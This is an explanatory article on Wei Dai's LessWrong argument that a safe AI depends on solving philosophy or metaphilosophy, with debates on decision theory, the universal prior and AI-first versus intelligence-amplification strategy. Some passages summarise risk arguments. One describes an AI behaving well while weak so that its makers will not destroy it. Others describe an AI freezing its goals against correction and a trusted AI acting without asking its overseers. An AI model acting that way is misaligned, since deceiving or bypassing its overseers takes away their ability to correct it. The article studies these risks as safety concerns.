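# Philosophical competence as an AI safety problem: Wei Dai's argument on LessWrong and what became of it

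## What were LessWrong and the Singularity Institute trying to do around 2010?

In debates about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), philosophical competence is the ability to reach right answers, or recognise wrong ones, on questions that have no agreed method, such as whether an animal's pain counts as much as a person's. Since 2010 the programmer Wei Dai has argued on the internet forum LessWrong that an AI cannot be safe unless it, or the people guiding it, can answer such questions correctly, and that nobody understands philosophy well enough to ensure this. He was writing for LessWrong's readers and the staff of the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that wanted researchers to build a benevolent superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability in every intellectual field). He based much of his argument on their assumptions, including the ones he came to doubt.

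### The Institute and its forum

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to LittleSis, a public database of organisations, the Institute originally aimed to speed up the arrival of AI and began to focus on risk in 2005. The change seems to have been less clear-cut, because Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) already discussed how to design a benevolent mind rather than a hostile or uncaring one. The Institute came to use "Friendly AI" to mean a superintelligent AI that reliably acts for human good.

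The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives the mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, and puts solving the open problems of Friendly AI theory first among its strategies. It also describes the Institute as the only organisation then dedicated to catastrophic risks from AI. The Institute was small, and with another $500,000 in donations it planned to hire two more full-time researchers, run a summer programme for mathematics and computing prodigies, and offer prizes. Yudkowsky was writing books on rationality and was to return to Friendly AI research after finishing them.

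Yudkowsky's work on rationality grew out of his work on AI safety. Around 2001 he had set up a mailing list called SL4, where, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, his correspondents' reasoning frustrated him. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, failed, and turned to safety research alone, but made less progress than he wanted. He then began teaching the habits of thought that he believed such research required. The LessWrong Wiki's older *History of Less Wrong* adds that he hoped for a culture that could sustain itself while he returned to research and continued to find and train new researchers. From November 2006 he wrote on Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose other main author was the economist Robin Hanson. In early 2009 he used those posts to start LessWrong, a community blog "devoted to refining the art of human rationality".

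By August 2011 the Institute counted over 100,000 unique visitors a month on LessWrong. It wanted to recruit supporters there and have users solve problems together, as it said they had already done in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Outsiders also learned about the Institute through the forum. *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post from the charity evaluator GiveWell, reported that readers had asked several times what a donation to the Institute was worth. Its writer knew about the matter only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and talks with the Institute's president, Michael Vassar.

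### Why the first superintelligence had to be Friendly

The Institute started from I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine clever enough to improve its own design would become better at improving it, and would soon far surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, granted that this "intelligence explosion" might run into diminishing returns as the machine used up the easy improvements, but they still expected it to be fast. They thought software was the obstacle to powerful AI, so by the time someone wrote the software, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies at high speed. They also saw no reason to think human intelligence was the upper limit, since humans are only the first species able to produce a technological civilisation, and possibly the least intelligent one that could.

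Such a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone, because people need energy and materials to survive, and an AI with almost any goal other than human survival could use them for something else. It might also behave well while it was weak, because its makers would destroy it if they discovered its goal. Good behaviour in an early version would therefore be little evidence that a more powerful one would be safe.

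The first such machine was considered decisive because its values were expected to become permanent. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) describes the default case as an AI whose builders have only shallow insight into it. The AI changes itself haphazardly, and its goals may drift, until it becomes clever enough to guarantee that no further change will affect them. Its values then "freeze (forever)". Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that would make him want to. Likewise, an agent that can foresee how a change would affect its goals will normally refuse it. This would preserve bad goals as well as good ones, and nobody would then be able to correct a bad AI.

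Hanson disputed this picture at length in a late 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that later appeared as a book. Yudkowsky said his argument would hold even if the explosion took two years rather than a week. Hanson answered that if people discovered the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy would be difficult but hardly unheard of. Another commenter objected to the cascade itself, arguing that a program might learn one trick for speeding up its own code, apply it everywhere and then have nothing more to gain, just as software tools had been tidying code for decades without any explosion. Nobody could settle this with evidence in 2008. For Dai's question, the speed matters less than whether answers become fixed. Whether it takes a week or a generation, a mistaken answer to a philosophical question does lasting damage once people lose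 the power to revise it.

The designers' own values were also probably not the right ones to freeze. Yudkowsky and colleagues observed that moral views had changed over the centuries, that most people regard the change as progress, and that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to re-establish slavery. Yudkowsky insisted above all that programmers should therefore not write their own convictions into the machine.

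Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed instead that the AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, wherever these wishes agree. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in this sense Fred wants box B. Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, or no one can predict them, the AI should hold back, and if necessary call a programmer or shut itself down.

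The question about the diamond is factual, but Yudkowsky went on to imagine Fred as a hunter-gatherer whose wishes must decide what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. Fred would then have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. The paper calls the procedure for getting from his present opinions to those answers "something complicated". Hanson objected in 2008 that the procedure, however abstract, was still Yudkowsky's own preference, and that many people would see building an AI to take over the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky replied that someone who offers to cut a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes the whole pie, even if both are doing what they prefer.

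### Wei Dai before 2010

Dai came to this debate from cryptography. He earned a degree in computer science at the University of Washington and worked in Microsoft's cryptography research group, according to cryptoanarchy.wiki's *Wei Dai*. The fullest record of his writing is Issa Rice's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, which mainly lists discussions he started. It begins in August 1994 on the cypherpunk mailing list, whose members wanted to use cryptography to protect privacy and free exchange. From 1995, he announced versions of Crypto++, his free library of cryptographic code, on that list. In November 1998 he posted b-money, a scheme for electronic cash among people who know each other only by pseudonyms.

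The Bitcoin white paper cites Dai's article on b-money, and that citation has made him better known than his writing on AI has. But he says in a statement quoted on the Bitcoin Wiki's *Wei Dai* page that Bitcoin's creator reinvented the idea without having read the article, and credited him afterwards.

Dai writes on his LessWrong profile that he created Crypto++ partly because he was worried about AI. That may well be true, but we have only his word for it, because no title in Rice's list from before September 1997 mentions AI or the Singularity. That month he began posting to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technological change, where one of his first threads was called "tunneling through the Singularity".

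On 15 January 1998 Dai announced the everything-list, a mailing list for people interested in the idea that all possible universes exist. If they do, copies of each person exist in many of them, and it is unclear what it means to call an event probable or how a person should choose. Dai posted on probability and decision theory there within two months, and in August 2002 he proposed "a framework for multiverse decision theory". In July 2005 he asked the list whether induction, inferring future observations from past ones, can be formalized at all.

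He was also on the SL4 mailing list from May 2002. He dates his first argument for pausing AI development to that list in 2004. That year he also opened a thread there titled "SIAI's direction" (SIAI stood for Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence), but his main dispute with the Institute over strategy came in 2011. He first posted on LessWrong on 7 April 2009, and on 13 August he published "Towards a New Decision Theory", the origin of updateless decision theory. In this theory, an agent chooses once, in advance, the best rule for responding to anything it might observe, instead of revising its beliefs after each observation and then choosing an act. This is probably part of the progress in decision theory for which the Institute praised the forum in its plan.

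Dai has supported himself throughout his time in AI safety, and he suggests that this made it easier for him to hold unpopular views there.

### The ideal agent and the study of philosophy

LessWrong's readers shared a rough picture of an ideally rational agent, and Dai wrote for people who already knew it. It has three parts.

An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) × U(o), where *a* is the action, *o* runs over the outcomes and U measures how good each one is. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent. Walking dry with free hands is worth 10, getting soaked is worth 0, and carrying an umbrella is worth 8 in any weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has an expected utility of 8. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always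 picks the action with the highest expected utility under a fixed measure of value, so it takes the umbrella.

Bayesian updating is the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The prior probability of each hypothesis is multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and the results are rescaled so that they add up to one. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one fair and one with two heads, and tosses it three times, getting heads each time. The fair coin had a one-in-eight chance of doing that and the two-headed coin was certain to, so the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 8/9.

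Updating needs a starting point, and in the coin case the number of coins supplied it. The universal prior is meant to supply one for an agent that knows nothing about its world. It gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to those with shorter programs, with each additional bit of length halving the weight. For example, two programs might fit equally well a string of digits that has so far run 010101. One prints 0 and 1 in turn forever, and the other does so for a thousand digits and then prints only 1s. If the second program is ten bits longer, it starts with about a thousandth of the first's weight, so the agent expects the alternation to continue.

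In theory, these together make a complete recipe for learning and acting. No real computer can fully carry it out, because the calculation runs over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. People used it as a standard to approximate. By 2010 Dai thought the standard was probably wrong or incomplete, and he based his argument about AI and philosophy on that suspicion.

He called his new subject metaphilosophy, an existing word for the study of what philosophy is, how it is done and what makes it succeed. Most people feel that it is not wrong to lie to save a life, for example, and whether that feeling counts as evidence in ethics is a question in metaphilosophy. Academic philosophers also argue about what their questions have in common, how much intuitions about imagined cases are worth, and whether their discipline makes progress. The field has had a journal, *Metaphilosophy*,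 since 1970.

Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) also covers the nature and practice of philosophy, but adds a question that academics had little reason to ask, "how should we program an AI to do it?" This changes what counts as an answer. A philosopher can advise a student to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together, an approach John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, and the student will more or less know what to do. A programmer would have to spell out which intuitions to keep, how much each principle may change and when to stop, or find a way for the machine to learn a skill that no one can spell out.

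In the same post, Dai guessed that the number of people who had thought seriously about metaphilosophy was "probably tiny". He was wrong about academic philosophy, where the journal *Metaphilosophy* was already in its fifth decade, but very likely right about the programmer's version of the question.

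## Why would a safe AI have to be good at philosophy?

### The argument of July 2010

Dai opened *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, which he posted on 27 July 2010, with an argument only a few lines long. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. To create Friendly AI, people must either solve most of the open problems in philosophy or solve metaphilosophy, so that they can program an AI to do philosophy for itself.
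2. They have decades in which to do this, not centuries.
3. Solving metaphilosophy looks slightly easier, or at least people have put less effort into it so far.

He concluded that more people should think about metaphilosophy, although he was not optimistic about either route. Premise 2 is a guess about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Premise 3 is modest but slightly doubtful, since a problem few people have tried may still be the harder one.

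Dai's argument depends mostly on premise 1, which he simply assumed in 2010. He gave his reasons in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), where he imagined an AI with control over the future of the universe. It would have to know which arrangements of matter are most valuable, and this would require a full solution to moral philosophy. Moral philosophy seems to depend on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. For example, the AI could not tell how valuable a world is without knowing which things in it are conscious. It would also need the right decision theory, theory of knowledge and philosophy of mathematics, or it might keep making bad or second-best decisions "for eternity".

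Dai knew this was a very high standard. He distinguished AI safety, which meant making sure a particular AI does not cause a disaster, from Friendly AI, which meant working out what kind of AI would waste as little as possible of the future's potential value. The commenter cousin_it would have settled for an AI that makes people on Earth better off, leaves the rest of the universe alone, and lets humanity decide later whether to expand. Dai asked how such an AI would stop people from running private simulations of hell or using up shared resources. Cousin_it then agreed that the AI would need power over people, though not over the universe.

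The smaller ambition leaves fewer questions to answer. But to ban private hells, the AI would still need a view on whether simulated people can suffer, which is one of the oldest kinds of question in the philosophy of mind.

### Why can humans do philosophy at all?

The rest of the 2010 post is about two puzzles that Dai hoped would offer a way into metaphilosophy. One is how humans have made any philosophical progress at all. His example was probability, which people once had no concept of. Then they studied gambles and expected value, began to treat probability as a degree of belief, and worked out Bayesian updating, expected utility and the universal prior. Most recently, he thought, they had begun to see flaws even in these. This progress is puzzling because natural selection favors traits that help foragers or farmers survive and have children, and it is hard to see how a talent for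 philosophy would have done so.

Dai offered three explanations and said that he did not know how to choose between them:

- Almost any mind can do philosophy, and expected utility maximizers are strange exceptions.
- Evolution produced the ability as a side effect while it was selecting for something else.
- The ability is rare, evolution seldom produces it, and humans have it by luck.

If almost any mind can do philosophy, engineers might get a philosophically able AI without trying. Dai still thought this possible in 2013, but saw no way to be confident of it in advance. If humans got this ability by luck, a machine that came about in some other way would probably lack it, however clever it was.

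Several commenters favoured the view that philosophical ability is a side effect of other evolved abilities. One suggested that people had evolved to tell stories and win political arguments, and that such minds should be able to do philosophy, though not very well. Another parodied the post by replacing "philosophy" with "astronomy", asking how evolution could have known that our species would one day need to look at the stars. The serious point is that eyes that evolved to spot predators in the dark can also see stars, and nobody thinks this needs a special explanation.

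A subtler objection was that humans might have philosophical blind spots they can never detect. The history of probability contains only mistakes that somebody eventually caught, so it cannot show how many remain. Dai agreed that nobody could be sure, but he thought humans had fewer permanent blind spots than one would expect from evolution. He saw a reasonable chance that they had none, because a single general ability to philosophise might overcome them all. His critic replied that people may just use many unrelated rules of thumb, which rarely all fail in the same place. That seems at least as likely, and if it is true, programmers could not hope to find one ability and copy it.

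Others doubted that philosophy had made progress, since philosophers agree on so little. Dai seems to have answered that their agreement on Bayesian updating and expected utility was "near total". But one commenter estimated that four out of five of the professional philosophers he had talked to knew neither idea. A graduate student in philosophy reported that few specialists in the theory of knowledge now reject degrees of belief, but that many doubt whether Bayesian methods will help with the questions they care about. So Dai's claim was wrong about the profession as a whole, but it was roughly right about the specialists, and their agreement is enough to support his example.

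### An agent that turns down a good policy

Dai claimed that some highly intelligent minds cannot do philosophy. His example was an expected utility maximizer that updates on all its evidence, which LessWrong's readers took as their ideal agent. He wrote that such an agent could not recognize that updating is sometimes the wrong thing to do.

Commenters explained this with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A being that is very good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the being asks you for $100. If the coin lands heads, the being gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the being is asking you for the $100.

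Before the toss, someone who follows the policy of paying can expect

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

A policy of refusing has an expected payoff of zero, because the being foresees the refusal and keeps its $10,000. But an agent that updates on the coin gives heads a probability of zero once it learns that the coin landed tails. It calculates that paying costs $100 and brings in nothing, so it refuses. An agent that follows Dai's updateless decision theory pays, because it sticks to the policy that looked best before the toss.

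Not everyone in the thread agreed that refusing was an error. Once the coin has landed tails, the $10,000 exists only in a world that never came about, and even a commenter who favoured paying granted that it is unclear whether humans care about such worlds. Another commenter proposed a version in which the agent must destroy itself on tails, and on heads the being would have created a hundred copies of it, somewhere forever out of reach. The calculation has the same form as before, but it is much less obvious that a sensible agent would comply. Someone also complained that one can always invent a game that punishes a particular way of thinking, and that in ordinary life people who ignore evidence do badly.

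The agent may also be less blind than it seems. If it hears about the game before the coin toss, it can do the same calculation as everyone else and will commit to paying. One commenter described an AI that rewrites itself to cooperate with any predictor that examines it after the rewrite. This AI corrects its behaviour without discovering anything wrong with its theory, and it would still see no reason to cooperate with a predictor that had examined it the day before the rewrite. Dai's claim therefore survives in a narrower form. The agent can find ways to avoid the losses that updating causes, but it cannot conclude that it should not have been updating in the first place.

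### The box that solves the halting problem

Dai's other example comes from a story in his *is induction unformalizable?* (2005). Aliens offer to sell humanity black boxes that solve the halting problem, which is the task of telling whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. The boxes answer one query per hour, and the aliens provide a free sample. Scientists test it thoroughly and find nothing wrong, and many people are ready to buy. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale because it is certain that no such box can exist. It attributes the sample's perfect record to chance.

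The AI reasons from a universal prior, which gives weight only to hypotheses that a computer program can express. No program can express the hypothesis that the box really solves the halting problem, so that hypothesis starts with a probability of zero. Evidence can't raise it, because updating only multiplies that zero by another number. Commenters in 2010 objected that the starting probability hardly matters once enough evidence has come in, which is true of any probability above zero, however small, but not of zero itself.

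However, the agent is less helpless than the story suggests. In an exchange that began with Dai's *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), Yudkowsky explained that the universal prior is a mixture of every computable way of predicting what one will observe, and doesn't assume that the universe itself is computable. If human brains are computable, the mixture includes the reasoning of a person who believes in the box.

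The guarantee is easy to derive. Let *M* be the mixture and *P* any computable predictor in it, with weight *w*. Since *M* is a sum that includes *w* × *P*, it gives every possible sequence of observations *x* a probability of at least *w* × *P(x)*. Now score each predictor by −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so that a lower score is better. Then

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + log₂(1/w).

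If *P* has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture can fall behind it by at most 100 bits in total, no matter how long the game lasts or what kind of universe produces the observations.

The agent can therefore learn that programs stop when the box says they will, and it can rely on the box in its plans. It will also find a better explanation than luck for the box's accuracy. One commenter suggested a box that searches for proofs up to some immense length. Such a box is computable, so it has a positive prior, and it would pass any test that people could practically carry out. The agent would mistake a real halting oracle for a very good imitation. One commenter who had defended Dai's example in 2010 later withdrew the argument after realizing that the hypotheses in the prior are programs that generate observations rather than whole universes.

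Dai at first conceded in 2009 that a human could not beat the universal prior at prediction, but he then looked for ways to do it. In one of them, someone with an impossibly powerful computer works out the next guess of an agent using the universal prior and always produces the opposite digit. The agent is wrong every time, while a person who always guesses 0 is right whenever the agent guesses 1. Yudkowsky answered that the agent's probabilities would drift towards 50 per cent, so it would lose only a finite amount under the logarithmic score. He also argued that any method of choosing will fail against an opponent clever enough to simulate it.

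Dai's better cases involve busy beaver numbers. BB(*n*) is the largest number of marks that a program of size *n* can print before it stops, and it grows faster than anything a computer can calculate. A person can write "BB(2¹⁰⁰)" in a few symbols and reason about it, but the shortest program that produces the number is astronomically long, so the universal prior gives it almost no weight. Dai described a betting game in which every round produces a 1, except that rounds corresponding to certain busy beaver numbers produce a 0. A person who recognises the pattern avoids many bad bets that the agent keeps making. One critic objected that this person starts with a hint about the pattern. Dai replied that the agent was supposed to do as well as any computable rival, even one with a head start.

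In the 2010 thread, Yudkowsky seems to have partly changed his mind. He accepted that in a universe with uncomputable physics, an agent that reasoned in symbolic logic might make better decisions than one that used the universal prior, though not better predictions of what it would see. He still thought the original halting-box example was wrong. Nobody in the thread could show that our universe contains anything uncomputable. One commenter asked Dai whether he had any reason besides intuition to side with the human, and another suggested that the human might simply be a bad philosopher.

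Dai's stronger point was that nobody knew how to repair the prior. A prior based on a more powerful kind of computer still rules out boxes that are more powerful than that computer. In 2005 he considered a prior based on descriptions in set theory, and found that it gave no weight to a device that could decide every statement in set theory. In 2009 he extended the argument to any probability distribution. His example was the first object, in dictionary order, to which the distribution gives a probability below one in *N*, where *N* is an unimaginably large number with a short name. Because this description is short, a truly universal distribution should give the object a fair amount of weight, but by construction this one does not. The logician Abram Demski suspected that the description was not well defined. Dai answered that it was, for any particular distribution that was itself well defined.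 If he was right, any fixed prior that programmers give an AI will leave something out, and they will have to hope that the omission does not matter.

### Are such mistakes objective?

The other puzzle in the 2010 post depends on these examples. If updating and the universal prior are wrong, they seem to be wrong for everyone, not just by human standards. When an expected utility maximizer fails to see this, the natural conclusion is that the maximizer is flawed. But when a mind with strange values fails to see that cruelty is bad, many LessWrong readers would have said only that its values differ from ours. Yudkowsky held that morality amounts to a large, complicated computation peculiar to human minds. Dai wondered why rationality should be different, since both tell an agent what it ought to do.

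Some commenters denied that rationality is more universal than morality. One imagined an agent that cares only about making paperclips but can follow an argument for a better decision theory. The commenter argued that such agents make rationality seem universal, though all they have in common is that they respond to certain arguments, and that one could equally define moral agents as those that respond to moral arguments. Dai was unsure, and wrote in the thread that he sometimes suspected that there is an objective morality that people are still "too stupid or philosophically incompetent" to discover. He was still working on the problem in 2013, when he published *Normativity and Meta-Philosophy*, which LessWrong lists under 23 April.

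The answer affects the consequences of a mistake. If ethics is like decision theory, an AI could in principle discover the truth about it without studying humans, and an AI with the wrong values would be in error. If ethics is a human peculiarity, the AI has to learn it from humans, and if it learns it incorrectly, clear thinking won't correct the mistake.

### What counts as philosophy?

Critics in the 2010 thread complained that Dai had never defined "philosophy". One thought he was using the word in two ways. His examples of philosophical progress were probability and decision theory, which many people would call mathematics or economics, but his example of philosophy's difficulty was ethics. If the successes belong to mathematics, perhaps an AI only has to be good at mathematics.

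A friendlier commenter suggested that the confusion arises because people stop calling a question philosophy as soon as it gets a definite answer. Physics was once natural philosophy, and economics grew out of moral philosophy. Someone, apparently Dai, agreed and added that this explains philosophy's reputation for making no progress, since people see only the questions that are still open. When sceptics asked what philosophy had produced lately, others mentioned mathematical logic, which had fully separated from philosophy by about 1930, and the logic of possibility and necessity, which Saul Kripke gave a firm foundation around 1960 and which computer scientists now use.

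Dai also seems to have replied by asking how anyone could turn a subject into mathematics "except by doing philosophy". Another reader expected an account of philosophy to require a great deal of neuroscience, psychology and linguistics. Dai answered that people might have said the same about decision theory before John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out expected utility maximization, and they would have been wrong.

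This is a good answer to the objection about labels. Whatever the skill is called, somebody has to turn confusing questions into precise ones, and a machine that can only handle precise questions will depend on others to do it. But a programmer could not use this answer to decide what to build or to check whether a machine has the ability. Dai later gave a fuller account of philosophical method, but the complaint persisted. A commenter on his *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) called the concept "hopelessly broad". Thane Ruthenis, in AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* (2024), still considered the lack of a workable definition the main obstacle to automating philosophy.

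Another critic asked why a highly intelligent mind's inability to do philosophy should count as a failing. Dai does not seem to have answered directly, but part of an answer appears in the thread, in an exchange about an agent that loses money betting on busy beaver numbers. One commenter said that perhaps making money was not the agent's goal. Another replied that this would excuse its choices but not its beliefs, since if it loses because it expects the wrong digits, it is mistaken whatever its goal.

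Dai's 2013 post suggests a more practical answer, which is that people who put an AI in charge of their future would suffer the consequences of its philosophical mistakes. An AI that cannot do philosophy may not be failing by its own standards, and nobody would have to worry about it if it only played chess. But people who relied on it to run their future could not argue it out of its mistakes. Dai had noted in 2010 that a utility maximizer would neither ask what it ought to value nor be persuaded by anyone else's answer.

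### Three ways to build a philosophical AI

In 2013 Dai identified three approaches that the builders of a Friendly AI could take to these unsolved problems, possibly in combination.

The approach Dai called Normative AI requires the builders to solve the philosophical problems themselves and write the answers into the machine. This would be hard, because philosophers have worked on some of these problems for centuries with little success. The builders would also have to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI might meet between now and the end of the universe. Dai worried about the ones he could not name. The few he could name included what an agent should do when others can copy it, and what happens to its values when it discovers that the world is made of quite different things than it supposed.

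A Black-Box Metaphilosophical AI would consult the minds of one or more human philosophers, but its builders would not themselves understand what philosophers do. Dai objected to the approach in general because it is difficult to test something you do not understand. He also objected to the designs proposed at the time, including one by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, because the AI would apparently need superhuman power before it could model a philosopher well enough to get any answers. Nobody could test it safely at that stage, and it was unclear what would stop it from causing a disaster before it became philosophically competent.

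A commenter who was apparently Christiano disputed this at length. He thought such designs could work with human or even lesser abilities, and he asked Dai to imagine serving an alien with very different values. He argued that Dai could do a decent job without sharing its philosophy, by keeping the alien safe and asking before doing anything drastic. Dai agreed, as long as he was no cleverer than the alien. But if the alien came to trust him and made him much cleverer, he replied, he might decide he understood its values well enough to act without asking, and be slightly but disastrously wrong. His earlier good behaviour would not have revealed this risk.

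Someone, possibly Christiano, replied that a slightly less clever version could notice the danger and warn the alien in time. This is a reasonable hope if abilities grow in small steps and the weaker versions know what to look for. Dai later returned to the larger question of whether such a system can leave philosophy to the humans it serves.

The remaining possibility, White-Box Metaphilosophical AI, requires people to understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. Dai thought this might be the most promising option, because its builders could start with a weak version, increase its power slowly, and check whether its philosophy improved, correcting errors while it was still too weak to outwit them. He knew of no strong evidence that the task was beyond human ability, because so few people had tried it. But he also saw no progress and no clear hints about where to begin.

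One commenter doubted that such an algorithm could exist. Derek Parfit showed that plausible principles about population lead to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, the conclusion that a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller number of very happy ones. Philosophers have been trying to escape it ever since because it offends their values, although it breaks no rule of logic. An algorithm for doing philosophy would therefore need to contain those values already, so its builders would again have to write in the answers or consult human minds. The objection is strong for ethics but weaker for the halting box, where people are arguing about what to believe rather than what to want. The commenter, however, thought that standards of truth are a matter of values too.

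Dai ended the post by saying that people probably could not solve these problems correctly, with high confidence, until they had become significantly smarter. He thought Yudkowsky disagreed because Yudkowsky did not find the problems all that hard relative to his own abilities.

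## What did Wei Dai think was wrong with the Singularity Institute's strategy?

If people are not yet good enough at philosophy to build a safe AI, they can either work on the philosophy or delay building the AI until they are better at it. Dai was already leaning towards delay in 2004, when he suggested on the SL4 mailing list that the Singularity Institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and planning for intelligence amplification. Intelligence amplification means making human minds more capable, either biologically or by emulating brains in software. He made the full argument in 2011, in the LessWrong post *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*.

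### Two thresholds

Dai asked which direction the Institute and its supporters should "nudge the future" in for the best chance of a good outcome. He thought Yudkowsky's instinct was instead to ask what quest to take on to save the world. He worried that talk of quests appeals to a part of the mind that evolved to impress other people rather than to plan.

He assumed that humanity would eventually want a Friendly superintelligence, whether people built it from scratch or reached it by improving human minds. He expected that without one, an unfriendly superintelligence would sooner or later appear or civilisation would collapse. So he shared the Institute's goal but disagreed about the order of the steps.

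In his main argument, Dai compared the minimum intelligence needed to build an unfriendly superintelligence, *u*, with the minimum needed to build a Friendly one, *f*. Presumably *f* is at least as high as *u*, because a Friendly superintelligence has to meet an extra condition. His impression was that the most intelligent humans, at level *h*, are at best just above *u*. In that case, they can build a Friendly AI only if *f* falls in the narrow gap between *u* and *h*. He thought it would be a surprising coincidence if the two thresholds were that close.

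This argument is about probabilities, and it depends on humans being just above *u*. If humans are far above *u*, the gap is wide and *f* could easily lie inside it. Dai offered the argument to spell out part of his intuition, and said that people had no good formal tools for settling such questions.

He also assumed that the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly AI rises and then falls as the builders' intelligence increases. A team with little ability can't build anything dangerous, and a team of extraordinary ability will probably either build a friendly one or know better than to try. Dai's estimate of the thresholds seems to put a team of today's best researchers in the middle, where the risk is greatest.

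He therefore proposed investing in ways of producing more geniuses, such as cloning or embryo selection, and trying to delay all significant AI work until these people had grown up. By geniuses he meant people at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, with IQs of 180 or more. Other possibilities were drugs, brain surgery, and emulating human brains and then enhancing them in software. He thought these plans were more likely to work, and that if one of them ended in disaster, the future would still be more likely to reflect at least some human values.

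Dai described cloning and embryo selection as known methods, although nobody had yet cloned a human being. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he credits the general idea to the writer Vernor Vinge, who listed intelligence amplification as a route to superintelligence in 1993, and to Carl Shulman of the Institute, who discussed repeated embryo selection in 2009. After reading Vinge in college, Dai expected whole academic disciplines to study which route humanity should take.

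### Yudkowsky's case for AI first

Yudkowsky had considered this alternative in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). If AI is naturally much harder than enhancing people, he argued, working on Friendly AI does no harm, because the enhanced people will arrive first. But if AI is easier, as building a 747 is easier than inflating a bird to the size of one, waiting for enhanced people could be fatal. He concluded that not working on Friendly AI could help in only a small range of cases, and would make no difference or do harm in a much larger range. Enhancement also had safety problems.

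He suggested this tentatively. He wrote that some method of enhancement might be easier and safer than AI and still powerful enough to matter, and that in that case he might switch jobs.

In the comments on his 2011 post, Dai answered that Yudkowsky had treated the difficulty of AI as one quantity when it was really two. Suppose that unfriendly AI and enhancement are about equally difficult, and that Friendly AI is much harder than either. Then the Friendly AI project will not finish first, but it can still affect which of the other two does. It takes people and money away from enhancement, and it can bring unfriendly AI closer in several ways:

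- People are competitive, so a team that sets out to build an AI gives others a reason to build one too.
- Unless the team keeps its secrets almost perfectly, its ideas and code will reach builders who care less about safety.
- The team may build an unfriendly AI by mistake.
- It is hard to campaign for slowing AI down while building one yourself.

Dai thought this combination of difficulties was plausible. If he was right, holding back helps in more cases than Yudkowsky suggested. Yudkowsky does not seem to have replied. Years later, Dai noticed that Yudkowsky had left many of his posts from this period unanswered.

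Justin Shovelain also wanted to put amplification first. He had independently circulated a document arguing for it, and told Dai that most of his two dozen or so readers agreed or nearly agreed. Dai then left the subject to Shovelain and does not know what became of the document. He suspects that Yudkowsky's insistence on building Friendly AI directly contributed to its disappearance, but says he has no direct evidence. Another researcher in the 2025 discussion remembered that one obstacle was people assuming MIRI was already working on amplification.

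### Objections in the thread

Several readers of the 2011 post disputed the claim that humans are barely clever enough to build an AI. One pointed out that humans seem barely clever enough to do many things, especially when those things are just becoming possible. This is a strong objection, because the feeling Dai relied on would arise just before any hard invention, whether or not human intelligence was the limiting factor.

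Another commenter thought the idea of thresholds was misleading, because people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and knowledge accumulates. The commenter pointed out that the same species invented both windmills and space shuttles. Dai replied that one could imagine a species clever enough to invent windmills by trial and error but unable to learn the mathematics needed for a shuttle. The commenter answered that less able people can still do science, only more slowly, and that the windmill-builders would probably reach orbit if their civilisation lasted long enough.

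Dai then limited his claim to the next hundred years. If AI took longer than that, he said, enhanced or emulated humans would probably arrive first without anyone's help. The commenter suggested 150 years, but agreed that a Friendly AI would take longer to develop than an unfriendly one, all else being equal. Given this concession, Dai can drop the thresholds and keep most of his conclusion, because the outcome of a race depends on how long each project takes.

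Dai's own plan might also have taken too long. One reader expected that if humans were able to build an unfriendly AI, economic and political pressures would make them do it within a few decades, before anyone could raise a generation of geniuses. Dai answered that Friendly AI would probably take too long as well. He argued that Friendly AI can't be easier than unfriendly AI, whereas the difficulty of enhancing people is logically unrelated to either, so enhancement seemed more likely to arrive in time. This doesn't quite follow, because enhancement could still take a very long time even if its difficulty is unrelated to that of AI. A cloned genius would also have to grow up and learn the field before contributing.

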